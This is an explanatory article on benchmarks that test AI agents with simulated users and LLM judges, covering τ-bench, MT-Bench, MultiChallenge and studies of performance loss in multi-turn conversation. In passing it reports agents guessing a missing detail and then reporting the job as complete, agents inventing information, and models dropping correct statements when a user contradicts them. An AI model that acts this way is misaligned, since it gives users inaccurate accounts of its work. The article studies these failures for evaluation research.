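# Interactive benchmarks with a simulated user, from MT-Bench to τ-bench

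## What a simulated user adds to a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are one-shot tests, in which the system receives everything it needs in a single message and is graded on its reply. In an interactive benchmark, the system has to finish a job by talking with a user who holds part of the information. A second language model usually plays that user. In *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the user is a customer of a shop or an airline. MT-Bench (2023) also runs over more than one turn, but its designers wrote the user's turns in advance.

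### The four parts

An interactive benchmark consists of an agent, a simulated user, an environment and a grader. The agent is the AI system under test. It talks to the user and may call tools, which are functions such as a restaurant search or a booking form. The simulated user is a language model that plays the customer. It follows a private text, the user instruction, that describes who the customer is and what they want and know. The environment is the database or device that the tools read and change. The grader determines at the end whether the agent succeeded. It often uses a final-state check, which compares the database with the required result, and sometimes an LLM judge, a language model that reads the conversation and grades it.

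In an invented task, a customer opens with "Can you book us an Indian place for Friday at eight?" According to the user instruction, the party has five people, and the customer should give that number only when the agent asks. The database lists several Indian restaurants, but only one, the Saffron Room, still has a table for five at that hour. The party size is hidden information, a fact that the task needs and that the agent can get only from the user. The restaurant's name isn't hidden, because the agent can find it with the search tool once it has the number.

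| Part | Has access to | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the conversation; its tools and what they return; any rules it must follow | the user instruction; the required result |
| Simulated user | the user instruction; the conversation | the agent's tool calls and their results; the required result |
| Environment | the tool calls | the conversation |
| Grader | the final database; the required result; in many designs the conversation | nothing, in principle |

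Yao and colleagues divided access in this way, and other designers have divided it differently, for instance by giving the user tools too. The user must still know something the agent doesn't. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent with all the user's information could complete the task without talking to anyone.

### Four ways to book a dinner

Suppose the agent asks how many people are coming, gets the answer "Five", searches, and books the Saffron Room for five. The database matches the required result, so the agent passes. The designer wanted a pass to mean that the agent noticed the missing information, asked for it and used the reply.

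Suppose the agent books a table for two without asking, and correctly fails the test. If the user instruction had happened to specify two people, the same behavior would have passed, and a check of the final state alone could not have shown whether the agent had asked or guessed. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents behave like this in *MultiVerse*, a benchmark of errands across simulated office and household services. They examined 18,000 attempts at tasks that depend on something only the user knows, such as the new time of a family dinner. In 29.5% of the attempts, the user never replied. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% when the user did reply. The 248 successes without a reply mostly came from a default choice that matched the answer key or from a hint in the files.

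The models differ in general ability as well as in how often they ask, so the gap between 4.7% and 50.5% does not isolate the value of asking. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra, which had the best average on these tasks, got a reply from the user in 96.2% of attempts; Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7%. A reply also does not prove that the agent asked the right question. Yang and colleagues read 30 first messages from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and found that 22 requested the missing information. In some of the other eight, the agent had guessed a value and reported that the job was complete. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark with a simulated user, lists a related error, in which the agent recognises that something is wrong with the task but makes up the missing information anyway.

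In the remaining two cases the simulated user is at fault. It may give the party size before the agent asks, by opening with "Can you book an Indian place for the five of us, Friday at eight?" The agent books for five and passes. The pass is sound evidence that the agent can search and book, but not that it would ask for the party size if it were missing, because an agent that would have assumed two people would also pass.

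The simulated user can also make a mistake. For example, the agent might ask how many people the table is for, and the simulated user might answer "Seven" when its instruction gives a different number. The agent then books a table for seven and fails the test, even though it did everything right. The database holds a wrong number, just as it would if the agent had guessed, so only a reader who compares the conversation with the user instruction can tell who made the mistake.

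### What a single message leaves out

If one message contains the whole request, including the party size, the test still covers searching and booking, but the agent has nothing left to ask. A designer could leave out the party size and check whether the reply contains a question, which would catch an agent that guesses. Without a simulated user to answer, however, the test would end there and could not show whether the agent would have used the answer.

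Testing memory requires a gap between when the agent hears a fact and when it uses it. The customer might give the number of guests in the second message, then move on to parking and a nut allergy, so that the agent does not book until the ninth. To test whether the agent can correct course, the customer has to change the request after the agent has acted. If the customer says "My sister's coming after all, make it six" after the agent has booked for five, the agent must find and undo its own work. A script written in advance could contain that line, but its writer could not know whether the agent would have booked by then.

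A simulated user can also test whether an agent keeps refusing when it should. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid, and the agent has to decline and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. A one-shot test could include the first refusal, but not a customer who comes back with a new argument that responds to the agent's last excuse. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues built simulated users who ask for services the agent has no tool for, wander off the subject, lose patience or send half-finished messages. They worry that agents trained and tested only with cooperative users will do worse with the public.

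### From recorded dialogues to language models

Replaying the user's half of a recorded human conversation fails as a test when the new system asks a different question from the system in the recording. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The recorded system asks what price range the user prefers, and the user says "Expensive would be great." A new system reasonably asks which part of town instead, but the replayed answer is still "Expensive would be great." Cheng and colleagues call this a policy mismatch.

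Cheng and colleagues then replaced the recorded lines with a simulator that read the system's replies. On MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 dialogues on errands such as restaurant booking, the success rate of one system rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and a different system took first place. The higher rate does not prove that the simulator gives a better test, since it may be easier to satisfy than a person. When they trained the simulator and system together, rewarding both for success, the rate reached nearly 98%, about what one would expect after joint training. The objection to recordings still holds. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, repeat it for present-day agents, noting that a recorded session does not determine how the user should reply once a new agent has done something different.

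Simulated users are much older than language models. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, trace them to information retrieval in the 1970s. Builders of spoken dialogue systems began using them in the 1990s, mainly for training. According to Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues, far too few for a system to learn from by trial and error. The survey adds that a system that learns from a fixed collection cannot try a strategy that nobody used in it. An early simulator, which Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini published in 1997, chose the user's next move from the system's last move alone, so it could contradict itself. In an example from the survey, a simulated traveller says it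 is flying from New York and, one question later, that it is going to New York.

Later designers gave the simulator a goal that lasted through the conversation. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes the best known of these designs. The user's goal consists of constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes one or more items off the top, and each reply from the system can push new ones on. In the paper's worked example, the system mishears the user, proposes a wine bar and asks about price in the same turn. The simulator pushes an answer about price onto the stack and then a correction on top of it, so the user first says "No, beer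 please!" and answers the price question a turn later.

Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's probabilities by hand, trained a dialogue system against it, and then had 40 people try the system. Of 160 dialogues, 145 ended with a suitable venue. In the paper's worked example, the printed goal contains no price range, so the simulator adds "cheap" when the system asks for one. This does no harm in training, where any consistent customer will do, but in a benchmark with one required result, such an addition could cause an agent to fail even though it had made no mistake.

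Simulators of this kind communicated in coded acts, such as "inform: area = central", and someone had to write the codes and rules for each new subject. A language model needs only a description in ordinary prose and can reply to whatever the agent says. Yao and colleagues gave such descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on training models specifically to play the user, most later designers have done much the same, telling a model trained as an assistant to act as the user. The assistant training shows in these simulated users' messages, which Dou and colleagues found to be longer and more polite than those of real users.

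### Why not hire people

Dou and colleagues paid about $10,000 for 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine models, or about $11 each. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes, for a total of over 300 hours. Their simulated users cost less than 3% as much. Yang and colleagues scored 71,280 attempts, about half of them in settings with a simulated user. Using people for that half would have cost about $390,000 at $11 per attempt. The actual cost would probably be lower, because an errand takes less time than the tutoring and writing sessions Dou and colleagues paid for, but few research groups would pay even a fraction of that amount each time a new model appears.

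Apart from what they cost, human testers are hard to hold constant. In about a third of the 34 cases where two crowdworkers took the same mathematics problem to the same assistant, one reached the right answer and the other did not. A developer who tests version one on one group and version two on another cannot easily tell whether the scores differ because of the versions or the people. A simulated user also varies, since a language model samples its words afresh in each run, but the designer can keep the model and the instruction fixed and run the task as often as needed.

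### Three faults, and two standards

Each fault of simulated users has its own name because each distorts a score differently. In an answer leak, the simulated user reveals the solution that the agent is supposed to find, as in "Just take the Saffron Room, it's the only one with a table for five." The risk is greatest when the simulated user has to know the solution to play its part. In *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024), the simulated user looks for an item that the designers have already selected, and its guidelines forbid leaks. According to *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the simulated user needs enough information to talk realistically but must not expose anything that would make the task trivial.

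Premature disclosure occurs when the simulated user gives the agent true details before the agent asks for them, such as "There are five of us, by the way." The agent was meant to learn this fact, so only the timing is wrong.

A simulated user fabricates when it says something that neither its instruction nor the environment supports, such as "Seven of us, and we'll need a high chair." It can also fabricate by agreeing, as when the agent asks "A table for two, correct?" and the user says yes with no basis for that number. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for building and checking simulated users, tests for both kinds of fabrication. It also tests for the opposite failure, in which the user says "I don't know" to a question that its instruction answers.

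Checks like these measure fidelity, or how well the simulated user follows the benchmark's rules and instruction. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) define their fidelity measure as "contract adherence, not human realism". Realism is how closely the simulated user behaves like real people in the same role. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) divides realism into what users do in a conversation, what they bring to it (emotions, personal circumstances, knowledge) and how they write, including message length and spelling mistakes.

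A simulated user should follow its instructions and sound like a person, but it can do one without the other. If the instructions specify a party of five, "The party size is five" follows them but sounds stiff, while "oh sorry 5, maybe 6 if dad's feeling better" sounds natural but breaks them. *Back in Style* (2026), a study of simulated users with assigned ways of speaking, reports that fidelity to the assigned persona did not guarantee natural speech. Zhou and colleagues warn of a simulated user that sounds natural but approves broken work. For example, it might thank the agent for booking a table for two when the party is five. Resembling real users is also a different aim from predicting how an agent will score with them. Bernard and Balog compared simulators on both counts and found cases where one simulator resembled real users more closely but another better estimated the system's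 performance.

The two standards conflict over premature disclosure. People who call a restaurant tend to give the number at once because they know the restaurant will need it. A simulated user that waits for the question is following a rule the designer made to give the agent something to ask.

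## MT-Bench: a fixed follow-up question and a model as judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote both user turns of every MT-Bench (multi-turn benchmark) conversation in advance, as described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The second question is therefore the same whatever the agent replied to the first. OpenAI's GPT-4 grades the answers afterwards but does not play the user.

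On standard tests of the time, such as the large set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU, a chatbot's score barely differed from that of the raw language model it was built on, although people strongly preferred talking to the chatbot. Zheng and colleagues wanted a test that would measure that preference.

### Eighty items, two turns each

MT-Bench has 80 items, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each item has two user messages. The agent answers the first, then receives the second with the first message and its answer still in context.

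One mathematics item gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. The second turn asks for an x at which f(x) = 0. An agent that got the first part right can answer immediately, because it has just shown that x = 2 works (and 2 is the only real solution). An agent that mistakenly answered f(2) = 4 gets the same second question, with no mention of the mistake. It has to solve the cubic from scratch, and if it finds x = 2, its second answer contradicts its first.

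Answers to most of the other items are open-ended. There is no final database state to check, and no program can decide whether a travel post about Hawaii is engaging, so an LLM judge grades them. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one agent's conversation, writes a short explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench score is the average of 160 ratings, one per turn. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two agents' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison can detect finer differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for 6 agents to 4,950 for 100. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but its ratings are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

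Mathematics needed a third method, because GPT-4 as a judge made mistakes on problems it could solve on its own. In one example, a customer buys books that cost $280 in total. One agent answered $115 and the other $295. The judge listed the correct subtotals, $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and marked the second agent correct. GPT-4 answered $280 when asked the question separately. Zheng and colleagues ran ten mathematics questions through the judge in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 judgments it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Telling the judge to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, but it still often copied the agents' mistakes into its own working. Reference-guided grading cut them to 3. In this method, GPT-4 first solves the problem without seeing the agents' answers, and its solution is then added to the grading prompt as a reference.

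A judge's own reference answer helps only when the judge can solve the problem. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for LLM judges, a judge built on the later GPT-4o also wrote its own reference answer first, but it picked the better of two responses only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge also sometimes misidentified what the second turn referred to. One item asks for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". One agent's second example was a Dalí painting and the other's was the Mona Lisa. When Zheng and colleagues gave the judge the two turns in separate prompts, it treated the Mona Lisa as both agents' second example and marked down the one that had correctly planned for the Dalí. Showing the judge both complete conversations in a single prompt greatly reduced such errors.

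### How closely the judge matched people

To compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 80 items from six models, from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a raw model without chat training. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who read pairs of anonymous answers and chose the better one, for about 3,000 votes. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen judges, for instance GPT-4 and one of the 58, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first turn, with GPT-4 comparing answers in pairs, the figures were:

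| Who is compared | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| A person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

Second-turn figures were similar: 66% and 85% for GPT-4 with a person, 67% and 82% for two people.

The paper's main claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, comes from the right-hand column. That column excludes ties, which include every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, so it covers 859 of 1,343 votes. Across all votes, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

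Agreement between two people is also an easy standard for a judge to meet. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore give the agreement between a person and the majority as the ceiling for any judge. With all votes included, GPT-4's agreement is 66%, well below the 81% ceiling.

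The agreement figures also depend on which models the judge compares. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality, and nearly always when one was far better. Including a model as weak as LLaMA-13B therefore raises the average. The judge is least reliable when comparing similar models, which is when a developer choosing between them most needs it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on two anonymous models' answers to their own questions, GPT-4 matched the visitors' votes 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them.

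When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of them had presumably missed something, but others may have given up a sound judgment because the explanation was fluent. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

### Position, length and self-preference

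Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1's inconsistency came partly from a bias toward the label "Assistant A", and renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%.

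This is a hard test, since even a person would struggle to choose between the answers in some of these pairs. When GPT-3.5 was compared with LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the swap in 98.8% of cases. It was also more consistent on mathematics and coding (86%) than on writing (42%) or the humanities (36%), where there is no right answer.

The remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers, and to record a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This doubles the cost and turns some small but real differences into ties. Showing GPT-4 three worked examples raised its consistency as a judge to 77.5%, but its verdicts came no closer to people's and each call cost four times as much. Single-answer grading avoids the problem because the judge reads only one answer.

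To test for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy before the original list, so that five points, for example, became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. However, an answer can be too long in ways that are harder to spot than repetition.

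Zheng and colleagues offer little remedy for verbosity bias beyond using GPT-4 as the judge. Their pairwise prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the judgment. The basic prompt for single-answer grading has no such instruction, and it lists "level of detail" among the qualities to reward.

The evidence for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the bias existed. A proper experiment would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

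They had no remedy for self-preference either, but later designers often use several judges. In *ComplexIF*, a test of following several instructions at once, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) averaged the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking. They advise readers to trust the ranking more than the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's self-preference, but it doesn't correct a bias that all three share.

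### What a fixed second turn can test

In the Hawaii item, the agent writes a travel blog post, and the second message is "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." The agent has to find its earlier text, keep the content and obey a new rule. Another item asks the agent to explain economic indicators, then to explain them again as if to a five-year-old. Both follow-ups make sense after almost any reasonable first answer, so a designer can write them in advance.

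The fixed follow-up questions stop making sense when the agent does something the designer did not expect. Suppose the agent replies to the Hawaii request by asking which island the user visited and what they enjoyed, as a human ghostwriter probably would. The next message is still the instruction to rewrite the previous response, so the agent must rewrite its two questions with every sentence starting with A. MT-Bench has no hidden information and no user to supply it, so asking questions can only lower the agent's score. It also cannot test recovery from a misunderstanding, because no user corrects an agent that misreads the first message, and the second message stays the same.

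Because the follow-up question is fixed, no simulated user can leak an answer or invent a fact. Every agent also gets the same questions, so a difference between two scores comes from the agents or the judge, not from a simulated user who was more helpful to one agent.

It is less clear how much the second turn adds to the score. People preferred Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 by a wider margin on the second turn than on the first, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that the second turn brings out more advanced abilities. But they also trained two versions of Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on LLaMA. The version trained on whole conversations between users and ChatGPT scored 6.00, and the version trained on only the first exchange of each scored 6.04. This is a single comparison on a small model, but if MT-Bench depended heavily on handling a conversation, the version trained on whole conversations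 should have done better.

A third version, fine-tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations, scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, compared with 2.74 for the base LLaMA-7B. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues say that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model the style GPT-4 prefers. A higher MT-Bench score could therefore reflect better style more than better knowledge.

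### MultiChallenge and later fixed-turn tests

In 2023, MT-Bench scores varied widely: LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39, GPT-3.5 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. Later models could therefore improve on GPT-4 by only about one point. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., January 2025) reported that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all scored close to perfect and that MT-Bench no longer separated leading models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) puts today's frontier models above 9.

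MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, also uses fixed turns, but harder ones. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns. Both the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies are fixed, and the agent writes only the last reply. In one conversation, a user looking for an Italian restaurant in Chicago for a dinner with his girlfriend mentions in passing that she has a nut allergy. Later he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, without mentioning the allergy again. The agent passes if its recipes contain no nuts.

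This item belongs to the largest of four categories, which tests whether the agent uses facts from earlier in the conversation. The other three test whether it keeps following an instruction from the first message, can return to an earlier version of a document after several edits, and stands by a correct statement when the user contradicts it. In one example of the last category, the assistant has explained that an e-reader must be registered once it is on the wifi. The user then says that the only step left is to choose a book, and most models agreed.

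Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also changed the judge's task. A judge that read the whole conversation and applied general criteria agreed with human raters only 37% of the time, probably because it missed the same things as the agents. So for each conversation, people wrote a yes/no question that the judge could answer from the last reply alone, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Agreement rose to 94%, but the benchmark has to leave out any conversation whose question is too hard for the judge.

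A model played the user while the designers were building MultiChallenge. It talked to one of six leading models and tried to make that model fail, and people then edited the transcripts. The designers kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed on it, so the first scores were bound to be low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 41.4%, and GPT-4o got 12.5%.

The best score has since roughly doubled from 41.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2026 update brought in a new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and revised 54 of the conversations. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported a best score of 65.7% in *MultiChallenge Update* and wondered whether 66% might be a soft ceiling. GPT 6.1 Sol (81.95%), Gemini 4 Argon (78.70%) and Muse Spark (75.52%) have all passed that level on the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company's research arm. Their margins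 of error are 4 to 5 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The hardest category in March was returning to an earlier version of a document, where models averaged about 38.5% and the best reached 57.5%.

A test with fixed turns can still be hard. In ComplexIF, which also fixes everything before the last reply, the best of 14 models met every formatting requirement in only 48.4% of tasks. Xu and colleagues found that the difficulty came from the number of requirements, and that conversations of ten turns were no harder than conversations of four. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also saw no trend with length. At these lengths, then, models have less trouble remembering what the user said than applying all of it at once.

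A fixed history keeps an agent's earlier mistakes from affecting its later replies. *RMTBench* (2025), a test of role-playing, tried five models both ways and found that they scored higher on average with ready-made replies in the history than with their own. A fixed history also removes the agent's choice of whether to ask the user a question. In the Chicago conversation, the assistant first asks the user for details that would help it recommend a restaurant, and the allergy comes up after that. Because the question is already in the transcript, an agent that would never have asked it starts from the same place as one that would.

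## The same task given all at once and given in pieces

One-shot and conversational tests usually contain different tasks, so a lower score on a conversational test does not show that the conversation caused the drop. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the tasks the same and changed only how the information arrived. They cut questions from existing one-shot tests into pieces and had a simulated user supply them one message at a time. The 15 models tested scored 39% lower on average than when given the whole question at once.

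### Cutting up an instruction

One of the questions comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the agent has to work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains a net 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The split version has five pieces, which Laban and colleagues call shards. The first is the question of how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four are the facts that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. An agent that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours, which fits the information it has.

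The first piece always gives the overall aim, and the rest must make sense in any order. OpenAI's GPT-4o split and reworded the instructions. To check that no information was lost, the researchers gave a model all the pieces in a single message, ten times in order and ten times shuffled. They discarded any instruction if the model's score with either version was below 80% of its score with the original. They then read and corrected the rest by hand, leaving about 600 instructions in six kinds of task.

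GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, plays the user. It sees all the pieces and the conversation so far, chooses the piece that fits best (often the one that answers the agent's question), and rephrases it in casual language. Its prompt describes a lazy person in a hurry who gives at most one piece per message, asks no questions, and replies with something like "I don't know" when no piece contains the answer. In two tasks, writing captions and summaries, the agent receives the pieces without a model playing the user. Nobody tells the agent that more information is coming.

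The conversation ends when the agent gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that this scoring favours the agent in the conversation, because it gets credit for its best attempt. It may have five attempts at a question split into five pieces, while the agent given the whole question has one.

### What the agents lost

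The experiment compares three conditions: the original instruction, all the pieces in one message, and one piece per message. These are the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two strongest models in the experiment:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
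| Write calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a school mathematics problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column, where the model gets all the pieces in one message, is the important control, because the score would already have fallen there if cutting up the task had lost information or the choppy wording had confused the model. Averaged over all models and tasks, models kept 95.1% of their original score when the pieces came in one message and 61% when they were spread over a conversation. Rewording hurt some small models more. OLMo-2-13B, for example, lost 13.5% from rewording alone.

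Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model in each condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. Stronger models did not lose proportionally less. The performance of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell by 37.5%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 38.2%. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell by similar amounts.

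One fact per message is an odd way to talk, so the researchers tested whether this explained the result by splitting each of 31 instructions into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two pieces than with the whole instruction, and splitting it further made little difference.

The kind of task matters more. When the user gave a German document to translate two sentences at a time, neither of the same two models did worse, presumably because an agent can translate each pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones. Laban and colleagues expect a drop when the agent has to produce something with several requirements and each new one changes the whole answer. This fits the later results of *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applied the same three conditions to factual questions with ten models. When the models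 answered without searching any documents, spreading the pieces over several messages lowered scores by 1.5 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. When they used a keyword search engine, most of the drop came from the rewording, which lowered scores by 11.7 points before any conversation took place.

### Best case and variation

An average can fall because the agent has become unable to do some tasks, or because it now does them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores for each instruction and computed two numbers:

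- aptitude, A = the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which stands for the agent's best case
- unreliability, U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

They then averaged each number over all instructions. The paper gives the example of an imaginary agent that always solves nine out of ten instructions when it gets them whole, but averages 60% in conversation. If it solves six instructions every time in conversation and the other four never, its aptitude has fallen from 90 to 60 and its unreliability is still zero. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90.

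The real agents looked more like the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst conversational runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

This is weaker evidence of intact ability than it seems. Four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong, and with only ten runs the percentiles are crude. An instruction gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 whether the agent solves it in three runs or eight. An agent can therefore show only a small loss of aptitude and still fail more often than it succeeds.

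Some of the variation also comes from the simulated user. The researchers tested this on 40 instructions by varying the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, unreliability in conversation was 49.8 at the normal temperature. It fell to 38.5 when only the user's temperature was set to zero, and to 30.5 when both were. When the agent received the whole instruction at once, setting the temperature to zero reduced unreliability from 16.0 to 6.8. Even at zero temperature, models do not always give identical replies, and a different word in the first reply can change the rest of the conversation.

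### Lost pieces, early answers and an obliging user

Part of the drop could come from the simulated user losing or garbling a piece. The one-message control can't detect this, because it uses the pieces as the researchers wrote them, not as the simulated user retold them. Laban and colleagues therefore checked a sample of conversations by hand (the paper gives its size as both 100 and 200) and found that 96% of the user's messages conveyed exactly one piece in full. The user later corrected some of the mistakes, and about 98% of the conversations were sound overall, so such faults explain very little of a 39% drop.

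The researchers' explanation is that agents answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on those guesses. In the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the agent made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The other four tasks couldn't be compared this way because agents usually answered straight away. However, the agents chose when to answer, and may have waited on problems that were easier to recognise as incomplete. Instructing the agent to wait would test whether early answers lower scores, but Laban and colleagues wanted to observe default behaviour and gave no such instruction.

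One of their attempted remedies provides a better test. At the end of the conversation, the user repeats everything it has said in a single message, and the agent gets one more try. GPT-4o averaged 76.6 this way on the four right-or-wrong tasks, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when it received only the pieces, all in one message. With the repetition, the agent has the same facts as it does when given only that one message, but it scores 14 points lower. The repetition keeps the simulated user's wording, so a garbled piece stays garbled, but the check by hand found few of those. Most of the 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, including the agent's own wrong answers, which it can still see. The correct Python programs that agents wrote in conversation were also 27% longer than those they wrote from the whole instruction, as one would expect if they contained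 leftovers from earlier guesses.

The user volunteers facts that the agent has not asked for, and no control addresses this because the experiment is designed that way. If the agent answers that Jay needs three hours, the user responds by mentioning the melting. An agent that never asks a question still receives every piece, so the drop cannot come from failing to obtain the information. For the same reason, the score does not measure whether the agent would have asked for it.

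An obliging simulated user may still make the drop larger. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption but just adds the next fact, which the agent treats as approval of its work so far. A real Jay might have said "no, that's too short, they keep melting." Laban and colleagues, by contrast, expect the drop to be larger with real users, who misunderstand terms, get frustrated, and sometimes never supply everything the task needs. Both arguments are plausible, but neither group tested its own with people.

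### Repeating, rewriting and retraining

The repetition at the end is not a practical remedy, since a system talking to a real person does not know which message will be the last. The researchers also tried repeating all earlier pieces in every message. On the same four tasks the scores were:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
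| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| The same, with everything repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Laban and colleagues say that constant repetition recovers 15 to 20% of the loss. That is right for GPT-4o, which recovered 18%, but too low for GPT-4o-mini, which recovered 31%.

They advise users to ask the model to summarize everything the users have told it, then paste the summary into a new conversation. Liu and colleagues automated this with a second model, which reads the conversation, ignores the agent's guesses, and writes one complete request for the agent. It follows rules that another model worked out by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions. This raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 48.5 to 72.6, still well below its score on the original instructions.

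Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own, because people's messages leave out information that no model can recover. That may be true of many real conversations, but in this test the simulated user has supplied all the information by the last message. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) closed most of the gap by training. One copy of a model saw the whole instruction, while another saw the pieces and learned to answer as the first did. Small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92 to 100% of their one-shot performance. Models trained this way may partly be learning the habits of a user who always supplies the missing piece eventually, so the gain could be smaller with real people. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the drop is inherent to conversation.

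### Has the drop shrunk?

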